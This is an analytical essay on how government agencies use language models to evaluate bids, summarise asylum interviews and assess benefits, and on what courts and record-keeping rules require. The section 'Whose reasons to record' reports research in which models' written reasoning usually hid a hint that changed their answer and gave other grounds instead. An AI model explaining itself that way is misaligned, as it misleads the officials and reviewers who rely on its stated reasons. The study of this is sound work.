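One American dispute depends on this difference. TRAX International lost a contract of roughly $450 million for support services at an Army missile range in New Mexico. An evaluation board listed the strengths and weaknesses of each bid, and a senior official then chose the winner. TRAX protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on such complaints. GAO accepted that one of the weaknesses assigned to TRAX was a mistake, but considered it harmless and rejected the protest in May (*TRAX International Corporation*,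 2026). TRAX sued in July. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026) reports TRAX's argument that the winning bid cost $29.4 million more, so correcting the mistake could have changed the result.

TRAX calls the mistake a "classic AI hallucination" because it referred to things that were not in TRAX's bid, but this is only an allegation, and a human evaluator can also confuse two proposals. The Army says the official who chose the winner did not use AI. It has refused to say whether the board did, according to TRAX's complaint, as reported in Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. TRAX also says the official simply adopted the board's findings, which would explain how a false weakness survived, whether a person or an AI produced it.

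Other bidders have had even less evidence. The company Salient CRGT alleged that AI had evaluated its bid to a defence agency, then dropped the argument, apparently because it lacked information. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) describes this case and a tender under which data from the AI tool's reports would not be saved. The Defense Department has acknowledged using AI to help evaluate several recent tenders. Federal News Network reports that no federal procurement rule specifically covers this use, although existing rules require an independent and documented judgment. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful protest will depend on missing documentation.

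These protests do not show how accurately models evaluate tenders, because only losing bidders bring them, and only when they suspect a mistake. An agency could measure accuracy by running old tenders through its tool and comparing the results with a careful human evaluation. Running each tender several times, with small changes in the prompt, would also test consistency. This matters because the agency has to treat bidders equally, and Marsh's tests showed how much a model's assessment can depend on the wording.

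### Why nobody caught the errors earlier

In the VA, NEH and Deloitte cases, a model filled a gap that would otherwise have told readers that something was missing.

| Case | The gap | What the model supplied | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA contracts | No details found about a contract | A reason to cancel it | VA employees reviewing a long list |
| NEH grants | Staff had marked the grant "N/A" | A one-line link to DEI | An acting chairman who did not know its origin |
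| Deloitte report | An incomplete citation | A full reference to a book that does not exist | Deloitte's reviewers, then the department |

A colleague who sees an unfinished footnote knows to look up the source, but may assume that the author has already checked one that looks complete. The client may in turn assume that the consulting firm's reviewers checked it.

Suppose three people read a report in turn, and each would catch 60% of its errors by checking properly. If all three check independently, about 6 of every 100 errors remain, because 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.064. If the second and third readers trust the first and don't check, 40 remain. A manager who knows only that three people approved the report cannot tell which of these happened.

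People made such mistakes long before language models. Authors have always copied references from other publications without reading them, and Fox's keyword search did not require AI. But a model lets people produce plausible filler with almost no effort. An official who spent five minutes on each of the 1,162 explanations would have needed about 97 hours to write them, and might have noticed that building codes for plastic pipes had little to do with diversity.

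### General-purpose assistants and undeclared use

Most analysts encounter language models through general assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot. In late 2024 the British government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. This figure is weak evidence because it relies on users' own estimates.

In an evaluation during the same period, Britain's Department for Business and Trade also observed a small number of staff doing set tasks with and without Copilot. Those using it summarised reports faster and better. They made slides faster, but the slides were of lower quality, and they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. In its survey, 22% of users said they had noticed invented information, and others may have missed it.

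Saving authors time can create work for readers. If an author saves seven minutes on a briefing and ten colleagues each spend an extra minute checking a doubtful figure, the office loses three minutes overall.

Such trials leave out tools that staff use without permission. National Law Review calls these "shadow AI" and warns that officials may be using them to review bids. Surveys probably understate this use, because they ask people to admit to breaking a rule. Approving particular tools doesn't solve the problem. Deloitte's client had approved one AI tool for analysing code, and the errors came from tasks that apparently seemed too minor to mention. To know where to look for errors, a department therefore has to ask which parts of a document a model wrote or changed.

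### How often this happens

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, June 2026) lists five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments. Such a list cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents officials produced with the same tools without serious errors. The VA and NEH cases are also weak evidence about ordinary procurement offices, because they come from an unusually fast cost-cutting campaign.

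Known cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove, such as citations to nonexistent books, which anyone can check in a library catalogue. Omissions, such as a study left out of a briefing, are harder to expose because journalists have no false statement to report.

Researchers could estimate how many government reports contain invented references by checking a random sample. If they checked every reference in 300 reports and found no invented ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all such reports contained any. Doing the same for reports published before 2022 would show how often human authors got references wrong without a chatbot. Finding relevant studies that a report left out would take much longer, because experts would have to search the literature on each report's subject.

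## What courts require of a decision made with machine help

The scholars who lost their humanities grants won in court partly because DOGE had made the decision without legal authority. Judges were asking who had made a decision long before officials had computers. In most countries, a judge who reviews an administrative decision checks whether the authorised person made it, considered the relevant facts, gave reasons and let the person affected respond. The judge does not decide the claim afresh. In recent cases, judges have also checked how much the agency knew about its own tool. A ruling binds only the courts of its own legal system, and most of the leading cases concern older software, but judges in several countries have asked similar questions about very different machines.

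### Who made the decision

When a law gives a power to one official, that official usually may not hand it to someone else. Lawyers call a breach of this rule unlawful delegation. A related fault, called fettering, occurs when the official keeps the power but follows a rule so rigidly that nothing about the individual case could change the result. An official who lets software refuse claims may be delegating. An official who reads every file but accepts every recommendation the software makes, because a manager has forbidden disagreeing with it, is fettering.

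A legislature can permit automated decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation, so a claimant cannot overturn a decision merely by showing that no person made it.

Where the law has no such provision, a letter from a computer might not count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer typed some details into a template, which produced a letter to Pintarich, who had a large tax debt. The letter set a date for him to pay about A$839,000, a sum that supposedly included interest. He paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest. Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office, holding that a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion and express it, and that the officer had never reached a conclusion about waiving the interest.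 The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought this idea of a decision was out of date now that machines do so much of the work.

Under the majority's reasoning, if an official sends a language model's draft letter unread and it grants a benefit, the agency might later argue that nobody had granted it. If the letter refuses the benefit, the claimant might argue that nobody has decided the claim yet.

Some limits on automated decisions in American benefits programmes come from staffing law. In 1939, after reports that political appointees were delaying payments, Congress required states to hire on merit the staff who run programmes such as unemployment insurance. Ho and colleagues trace how this rule against patronage came to restrict automation. A January 2021 letter from the Department of Labor reserves four tasks for these civil servants: advising claimants on eligibility, analysing facts to reach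 a decision, making the decision, and supervising people who do these tasks. Read literally, the letter rules out chatbots that tell claimants whether they qualify, and perhaps tools that analyse a case for an adjudicator. It also forbids automated findings of fraud like those made by Michigan's MiDAS system. But the department's 2012 handbook allows automated decisions when the facts lead to only one conclusion. Ho and colleagues argue that such contradictions left states to choose between breaking the staffing rules and missing their deadlines.

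The SNAP rule is narrower, since it covers only interviewing applicants and certifying that they are eligible. USDA reads the regulation as requiring a civil servant to make the final decision, though the regulation does not use the words "final decision". A worker who approved everything the software had prepared might satisfy this rule, because it specifies who must act but includes no test of whether that person used any judgment.

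### When a machine's output counts as the decision

Under European data protection law, the rules for a decision depend on how much influence the machine had. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, when a contract makes them necessary, or under a law that protects the person's interests. As *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, explains, lawyers had long worried about the word "solely", because the article would protect almost nobody if a clerk's signature were enough to avoid it.

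The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the article in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated it. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in National Law Review). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

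The judges wanted to close a gap that SCHUFA's view would leave in borrowers' protection. The credit agency understood the score but would owe the borrower no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. A benefits office that buys software from a company could leave its claimants in the same position.

The ruling makes the override rate legally relevant. Polish job-centre counsellors, who almost never changed their software's results, behaved much like the German lenders. The court's test concerns how much a score influences a decision, not how accurate it is, so even a very accurate score could fall under Article 22 if officials always followed it. The British model for benefit advances probably falls outside Article 22, because staff never see the score and approve many of the requests it flags.

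To stay outside Article 22, an agency therefore needs meaningful human involvement. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token check is not enough, and the person involved must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. Officials who applied averaged incomes in the later years of Robodebt would have failed this test because they could not reject the averaging.

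Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they inform the person and allow them to comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's religion, political opinions, ethnicity or sexuality. Asylum interviews are full of such data, so the Home Office would struggle to defend a refusal in which the caseworker's part was a formality.

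The phrase still leaves hard cases unresolved. A caseworker may have full authority to grant a claim but know about it only from a machine summary, and neither SCHUFA nor the text of the British act specifies how much of the file a person must read.

### Whether the decision rests on the right facts

An official must consider all the facts that the law makes relevant and no others. South Africa's High Court applied this rule to software in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The case concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month to adults with almost no income. People apply online, and software compares their details with government databases and checks their bank accounts. At the time of the ruling, anyone who had received more than R624 in the month failed the bank check.

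The software counted every deposit as income. A woman with no earnings would fail the check if her brother sent her R700 for their mother's medicine, although the money would be neither hers nor regular. Judge Twala held that income means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and declared the regulations that authorised the two checks invalid. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them after their circumstances had changed. The government argued that applicants should keep the records up to date, which the judge called absurd.

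The judge also found that the government had kept the checks in order to reduce the number of people it paid. The National Treasury had defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for a programme with millions of applicants. That defence has some force, since no agency could interview everyone each month, but a practical check can still measure the wrong thing.

The effect of the software alone is harder to establish. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall to the new digital process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have excluded many people even if every check had been accurate.

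The government appealed. Campaigners pointed to a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for applicants' own appeals, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. The rejection rate is a poor measure of accuracy because applicants could not submit new evidence. At the hearing in August 2026, judges asked whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online, and the Treasury warned that widening the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, as Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa*. The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons' *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). An appeal normally suspends such an order in South Africa, so the High Court's judgment may be overturned before it changes anything for applicants.

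### Reasons, and a chance to answer them

Canadian visa officers use Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays details from many applications in rows and offers standard wording for refusals. Applicants have argued that the tool, not the officer, refused them. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), the Federal Court accepted that software had assembled some of the material but found that an officer had made the decision. It held that the decision had to be reasonable on the record, and the judge wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance". Other judges of the court have ruled similarly when applicants could show only that an officer had used Chinook.

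This approach protects claimants when the fault is visible in the reasons. The same court often sets aside visa refusals that ignore the applicant's evidence and give only a few standard sentences, whatever software produced the text. The approach works less well when the reasons sound convincing and the fault lies in what the officer never saw. A judge could detect that fault only by comparing the reasons with the whole file, and the applicant has to know what to point to.

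European law gives people more insight into a decision when it is automated. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled for a customer whom an Austrian mobile operator had turned down because of an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company need not hand over its algorithm, but it must explain the procedure and principles it applied, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*. A court can examine trade secrets in private. Giving customers only a formula would not be enough, but telling them how different data would have changed their result may help.

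That right applies only if the decision is automated in the sense of Article 22. An agency that adds a person with real authority may therefore owe claimants less explanation of the software, even if the software still shaped the result. This is probably the case for most language-model assistants.

In the United States, the chance to respond comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, the likely value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government.

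*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a statistical formula that Idaho used to turn assessment results into yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The state cut some people's budgets without explaining why and at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The claimants' lawyers learned that, because of errors and gaps, the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it had meant to build the formula on. In 2016 Judge Winmill ruled that the formula arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and that the procedure for challenging it was inadequate. People could not see the standards behind their budgets, so they had little to argue about at a hearing.

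In 2018 a state judge ruled against an Arkansas agency that used an algorithm to set home-care hours, because the agency had adopted it without the public notice and comment that state law required. The judge did not find that the algorithm was inaccurate, and the agency could in principle have adopted it again by the proper procedure.

### How much an agency must know about its tool

In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined tax, benefits, housing, debt and other records to flag people for possible fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, and the people it flagged were not automatically told. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. It did not decide whether a flag was an automated decision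 under Article 22 of the GDPR, so a tool can be unlawful even if a person makes every final decision.

The SyRI judges did not find that the model was inaccurate or biased, and because it was secret they could not have known. Under their ruling, the state bears the consequences of that secrecy, whereas in the Canadian cases the consequences fall largely on the applicant, who has to show that something went wrong.

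The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Bridges*, a 2020 case about police use of facial recognition. South Wales Police had never tried to find out whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer had refused to describe its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. An agency that buys a language model from an outside company is in much the same position, but it can test the model on its own cases without seeing the training data.

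English judges also require officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide, a rule known as the Tameside duty after a 1976 case. The duty is usually easy to satisfy, because judges intervene only if no reasonable authority would have thought the inquiry sufficient. They demand more when a mistake could deprive someone of their life or freedom.

Ho and colleagues argue that a US agency probably violates due process if it adopts AI without evaluating it. Under *Mathews*, judges must weigh the risk of a wrong decision, and an agency that has never measured this risk cannot know whether its software or its staff make more mistakes. The argument is sound, and the Idaho case supports it, though in that case Judge Winmill had evidence of specific defects. An agency could still reply that nobody has measured its staff's error rate on the same cases either.

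### The AI Act and its delayed start

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance, so claimants do not have to wait for a court to define them. It classes AI as high-risk if public bodies use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum claims.

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight by design (Article 14) | Developer | Users can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and reject or stop it |
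| Oversight in use (Article 26) | Agency | Staff have the competence, training and authority to oversee the system, and the agency tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Agency | A person whom a decision harms can learn what part the system played and the main elements of the decision |

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments delay the two oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter and keeps its original start date. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are also delayed, so it will probably have little effect until the end of 2027. Systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030 to comply.

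Article 86 would close much of the gap that Article 22 leaves, because it also applies when a person makes the decision based on the system's output. But the act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment, unless they profile people. The developer of a summary tool could argue that a summary is only preparation. The act also names automation bias and calls for systems to help staff stay aware of it, although general warnings did little to reduce it in the flight-simulator experiments.

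### The legal opinion on Britain's asylum tools

No court has yet ruled on the Home Office's summary and policy-search tools. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion from March 2026, sets out how a challenge might go. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote it for a campaign group, Open Rights Group, using only public information (Doughty Street Chambers, *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making*). It therefore shows which arguments are available but not which would win.

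The barristers think an AI tool that helps a caseworker decide asylum claims could be lawful with proper safeguards. If a model decided the claims itself, that would breach Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids sending people back to torture and requires a rigorous assessment of the danger. The barristers do not argue unlawful delegation or fettering of discretion, because caseworkers seem to use the tools as aids, but they add that actual practice could change this.

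The barristers' main argument is that a caseworker must personally consider everything important that the claimant said, and that a model having processed it is no defence. They see no problem if the caseworker reads the whole transcript as well as the summary. If the summary replaces the transcript and omits something important, the decision may be unlawful. A false statement in the summary could also lead to a decision based on a mistake of fact. They suggest that an index pointing to the paragraphs where a claimant describes, for example, torture would be safer.

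The barristers argue that the duty to inquire required the Home Office to measure the tools' errors, their effect on the quality of decisions, any bias, and whether simpler methods would save as much time, and then to keep monitoring all of these. The department can point to its 2024 pilots and to the summaries it has checked since April, but it acknowledged that the pilots were too small to test fully for differences between groups of claimants. The argument about the duty to inquire is probably the strongest, because it does not depend on proving that a particular caseworker relied on a particular summary.

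The barristers also believe that claimants have a right to know about the tools and to see the summaries the tools produce. They base this on fairness, openness and data protection law, which lets people see their personal data and correct mistakes in it. An exemption applies where using those data rights would harm immigration control, but the barristers do not see how it could cover a summary of the claimant's own words.

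The Home Office responds that people make the decisions. Before the rollout, it said in a freedom-of-information response quoted in the opinion that it would not tell claimants about the tool, because the tool is an extra aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. It has kept to this position since.

If caseworkers do read everything, that largely answers the argument about relevant facts, as the barristers accept. It also weakens the fairness argument, because English courts usually require officials to disclose the substance of the case against someone, and a summary that nobody relies on is not part of that case. It does not answer the argument about inquiry, or the one about personal data, since the department holds the summary whether or not anyone relies on it. The dispute depends heavily on what caseworkers read, which the reported time savings leave in doubt.

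### What remains unsettled about drafted and summarised text

The nearest precedent for a summary that leaves out a fact is *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), which did not involve a computer. An Australian minister approved a land grant on the basis of a departmental brief. A mining company had told the government that an official report misjudged how the grant would affect it, but the brief left this out. The High Court of Australia accepted that ministers may rely on summaries, but held the decision invalid because the minister had not considered a fact that the law required him to consider.

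A court could apply the same reasoning to a language model's summary. It might not need to find the caseworker at fault, since the minister had not known about the company's submissions. But the Home Office could distinguish the case because its caseworkers have the transcript and a duty to read it. No court has settled whether skimming a transcript with a summary in mind counts as considering its contents.

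It is also unclear whether a summary can be an automated decision under SCHUFA. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit scores with AI systems that prepare decisions. The comparison is plausible for a tool that recommends refusal. But a summary makes no recommendation, so a court would have to decide how an official can "draw strongly" on a text that determines what the official knows but not what to conclude.

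Judges have long accepted reasons that a junior colleague drafted, provided the official read and adopted them. English courts are wary, however, of reasons an official writes after a decision to defend it. An official who decides first and then asks a model to write a justification could produce something similar, but bearing the date of the decision. The ruling on the humanities grants does not settle whether an authorised official may sign reasons a model wrote, because the people who decided in that case had no authority to do so.

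A claimant can raise these points only if they know that a model was involved. The Canadian applicants knew about Chinook, but an asylum seeker in Britain may have to start a court case to find out whether there was a summary.

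## What the record of an assisted decision should contain

Claimants who learn that a model played a part in their case also need to know what it did. For asylum seekers in Britain, finding out is close to impossible. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reports that the Home Office refused a freedom-of-information request for the prompt, the instructions it gives the model that summarises interviews. Without the prompt, nobody outside the department can tell whether the model is told to include the facts that usually settle a claim.

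### What outsiders could not find out

The department has also withheld most of what it knows about how well the tools work. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a ruling of 8 June by the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces Britain's freedom-of-information law, let it withhold material on the evaluation of the asylum pilots. The department relied on exemptions for policy still being developed and for information received in confidence. Caseworkers had by then been using the summaries for six weeks. Norris told Parliament in April that the department had completed data-protection and equality assessments before the pilots, but he would not commit to publishing the data-protection ones.

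In an earlier dispute, a requester asked the Home Office what caseworkers see when its rule-based tool recommends which immigration cases to act on next. The department released user guides and an impact assessment with passages blacked out, arguing that migrants who knew how the tool ranks cases could arrange to have a low priority. The requester answered that people would also need to know how much each factor counts and be able to change the factors that apply to them. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) sided with the department. The department's argument has some force for a tool that sets enforcement priorities, but it is much weaker for an instruction telling a language model to summarise a transcript, unless the instruction also lists the signs of a false claim.

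Outsiders often cannot tell whether a tool exists. The OAIC, Australia's information regulator, reviewed 23 agencies whose legislation permits automated decisions. Four disclosed that they made such decisions, two probably made them without saying so, and the regulator could not determine whether the other 17 made any.

When officials use a chatbot outside official systems, the department may have no record of the chat for anyone to request. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), the regulator accepted that the Home Office held no information in answer to a request about its use of ChatGPT. Inspectors had found that year that asylum staff were using ChatGPT inappropriately. Both findings can be true because a chat in an employee's private account never reaches the department's files.

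OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs that reporters obtained from city staff in Washington State. Most were mundane, such as a request to make a letter in the mayor's voice sound less aggressive. But staff had also used ChatGPT to write evaluation matrices for contracts, the grids that officials use to score bids. A losing bidder who saw only the finished grid could not have known that a model had helped choose the criteria.

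### Why the finished letter is not enough

Most agencies already keep the decision letter and the documents the claimant sent. In a dispute, a reviewer could in theory give the same documents to the same model, but the output may differ from what the official saw.

Language models can answer the same question differently. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times with random word choice switched off. They still got 80 different texts, because the computers process requests in groups of varying size, which changes the rounding errors. They also found a way to remove the variation, but an agency that rents a supplier's model cannot apply it without the supplier's help.

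The model itself may also have changed. OpenAI released three dated versions of GPT-4o in 2024 alone. Open Rights Group warns that Microsoft, whose cloud service runs the asylum tool, could replace the version without the Home Office noticing. Microsoft lets customers fix the version, so the department can prevent this until Microsoft retires that version. A small change to the prompt can alter the results as much as a new version can.

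The documents officials consult also change. SNAP income limits rise every October, and the Home Office rewrites its country notes as conditions change. A reviewer who checks a September refusal against the November manual may see a mistake where there was none, or overlook a real one.

Officials also edit what the model gives them, as the Colorado adjudicators usually did. If an agency keeps only the final version, a reviewer who finds a false sentence in it cannot tell whether the model or the official wrote it, and so cannot tell whether the agency should change the tool or talk to the official.

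### Whose reasons to record

An agency has good grounds not to file a language model's written reasoning as the reasons for a decision, because experiments show that this reasoning can leave out what influenced the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. In the other cases, the models usually justified the new answer on other grounds.

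A caseworker can hint at an answer without meaning to. If she types "confirm that this applicant is over the income limit", the model may agree because of the wording and then support its answer with figures from the file. The explanation would look sound, and a reviewer could not see how the question had influenced it unless the agency had kept the question.

Both models are now old, and hints planted in test questions are an artificial case. Newer research is more encouraging. In late 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of most frontier models was a fairly reliable, though imperfect, basis for detecting how a model had reached its result, and that detection was more reliable when the reasoning was longer. However, agencies may not get that text, because suppliers often show customers only a summary.

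The official's reasons need their own field in the record, separate from the model's explanation. The person with the power to decide is legally expected to give reasons, and even an honest explanation from the model would not be that person's. Australian guidance from the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) likewise says public servants should be able to explain and justify their decisions and take ownership of them. The model's explanation is worth keeping as part of its output.

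### The record, filled in for one denial

Suppose Mrs Dale, who is 67 and lives alone, applies for SNAP. She gets $1,700 a month from Social Security and pays $700 for a home-care aide and $135 for prescriptions. Because of her age, she has to meet only the limit on net income, which is income after deductions. In round numbers, the limit is $1,300 and every household deducts $200. People aged 60 or over can also deduct medical costs above $35 a month. Her housing costs are too low to affect the calculation. The benefit is $300, the maximum, minus 30% of net income.

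| | Medical costs missed | Medical costs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| Standard deduction | $200 | $200 |
| Medical deduction ($835 − $35) | $0 | $800 |
| Net income | $1,500 | $700 |
| Result | Denied | Eligible for $90 a month |

The state uses a language model to summarise files, and the summary leaves out the applicant's medical costs. A caseworker denies the application. The next table lists what a full decision record would contain, with the entries for this case.

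| Field | What the agency stores | Mrs Dale's case |
|---|---|---|
| Input files | Each document the model received, its version, and the text the software extracted from it | Form (pages 1–3), Social Security letter (page 4), rent and utility bills (5–6), care invoices and pharmacy receipts (7–9), all legible |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, settings and full instructions | Version of 3 June; prompt 14, which asks for household members, income and housing costs |
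| Passages retrieved | The rules the tool looked up, as they stood that day | Net income limit and standard deduction, October manual |
| Raw output | The model's text before anyone changed it | Net income of $1,500, over the limit; nothing on medical costs |
| Edits | Differences between the raw output and the version the official used | Spelling of the applicant's name |
| Evidence opened | Original pages the official looked at | Pages 1–4 |
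| Time spent | Minutes with the file open | 6 |
| Reasons | The official's own grounds, with the rule and page numbers | Net income over the limit; income proved on page 4 |
| Checker | Who checked the decision and what they opened | A supervisor, who opened only the summary |
| Notice | Exact text, date and method of delivery | Posted 12 November; income too high |

Mrs Dale asks for a hearing. The reviewer first checks the official's reasons and finds the arithmetic correct. But Mrs Dale is over 60, so the reviewer also looks for medical costs in the documents she sent and finds them on pages 7 to 9. Counting them makes her eligible. An agency that had kept no records about the model could still have corrected the decision from the ordinary case file, but it would probably have blamed the caseworker for careless reading and investigated no further.

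The other fields let the reviewer find the cause. The software extracted the text of pages 7 to 9 correctly, so the scanner was not at fault. The caseworker did not delete the medical costs, because they were already missing from the raw output. Prompt 14 never asked for them. The caseworker and the supervisor both worked from the summary, and neither opened the invoices. The caseworker could have caught the omission, but the prompt caused it, and it may have affected everyone over 60 whose file went through prompt 14. The agency can now search for those applicants and recheck the ones it denied because of their income. When tribunals cancelled Robodebt debts one at a time, Australian officials did not routinely look for other people affected by the same error.

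Other entries in the record would have indicated a different problem. If the extracted text of page 7 had been blank, the agency would need to fix its scanning. If the raw output had listed the invoices and the caseworker had removed them, the reviewer would question her. If she had written in her reasons that a home-care aide does not count as a medical cost, the dispute would be about the law.

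Federal SNAP rules already require a case file detailed enough for a reviewer to judge whether the decision was reasonable and accurate. Most of the fields above only extend that requirement to the model's part in the work, and software can fill in all of them except the reasons.

The reasons field therefore needs the most careful design. Given a blank box, an official is likely to write only "over the income limit". A better form would require her to list which deductions she considered and where she looked for each. Mrs Dale's caseworker would then have had to write that she had found no medical costs in pages 1 to 4, and the supervisor might have asked about the other five pages. A few cases would still be missed, since an official in a hurry can write "none found" without looking, but the log of pages opened would show that she had not looked.

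If an agency can keep only part of this record, the most useful parts are the list of input files, the prompt version, the raw output and the reasons. Time spent is the least useful, because six minutes might mean that the official was careless, or that she knew the rules well and the file was short.

### What current rules would preserve

Rules on keeping records were written for letters and memos, and they treat the same summary very differently from one country to the next.

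NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memo issued by the US National Archives on 21 August, sets out how federal law applies. It would not cover Mrs Dale's state agency, but it does cover federal decisions on veterans' claims. Whether material produced by an AI system is a federal record depends on how it is used, for example whether staff relied on it in a decision or passed it to colleagues. A summary in a veteran's claim file would therefore probably be a record. Prompts are likely to be records only if the agency saves them in its own system and either circulates them or uses them for official purposes. A chat that stays on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude is not necessarily a record.

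The memo also lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. The disposal schedule behind the memo excludes anything an agency needs as evidence of its decision-making, but the memo's one-line definition omits this condition, so officials could wrongly conclude that they can destroy a summary once the decision letter is ready. NARA suggests that agencies may decide to keep the prompts staff use to search for documents in freedom-of-information cases, since someone may have to swear to how they searched. A veteran who appeals has just as good a reason to want to know how a tool searched their medical records.

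A Washington State appeal court held in *Belenski v. Jefferson County* (2015) that automatic logs of staff internet use were public records. The law firm Schwabe reasons that if an automatic log counts, a prompt that an employee typed on purpose must count too, and MRSC, which advises the state's local governments, thinks this is most likely right. King County, which includes Seattle, already tells staff that prompts and results on county business are public records and must be kept for as long as their content and function require. The question is open in California, where CSDA (2026), an association of local public agencies, reports that people have begun asking for prompts and usage logs.

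The difference affects how officials behave. Under the federal approach, using the approved tool creates a record, but an official who asks a private chatbot and retypes the answer may leave none. An agency that wants good records therefore has to forbid staff from using outside tools on cases and give them an approved tool that works well enough for them to comply.

The most useful guidance on individual decisions is the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, which requires agencies to keep AI output that staff rely on to support a decision. Mrs Dale's summary would be kept, but her prompt might not be, because the guidance leaves prompts to a risk assessment and expects that agencies can usually discard them. That is sensible for a prompt that tidies up an email, but in her case the prompt caused the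 error. The guidance adds that if an agency decides it needs to keep prompts as evidence but cannot do so, it may have to reconsider using AI for the task.

Australian agencies must also publish a statement about their use of AI. The National Archives of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* shares some of its wording with the statements of 18 other agencies, according to researchers who track these statements. A claimant can learn little about any one decision from wording that fits 19 agencies.

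Canada's directive on automated decisions covers more tools than most such rules. It applies to any system that assists an official's judgment on a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes, as an example, tools that summarize client information for officers who determine eligibility, even when an officer makes the final decision. The European AI Act may not cover such tools. The directive also applies to pilots that affect real clients, so equivalent British rules would have covered the Home Office's 2024 trials.

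For decisions with more serious effects, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a meaningful explanation, in plain language, with every denial. The 2023 version, which the government has since amended, also requires departments to document the system's decisions and make the data it uses and generates traceable. It does not list the items to store, so two departments could comply while keeping very different records. It also leaves a gap for updates, because retraining a model requires a new assessment only if it significantly changes what the system can do, and someone has to test the new version to know that.

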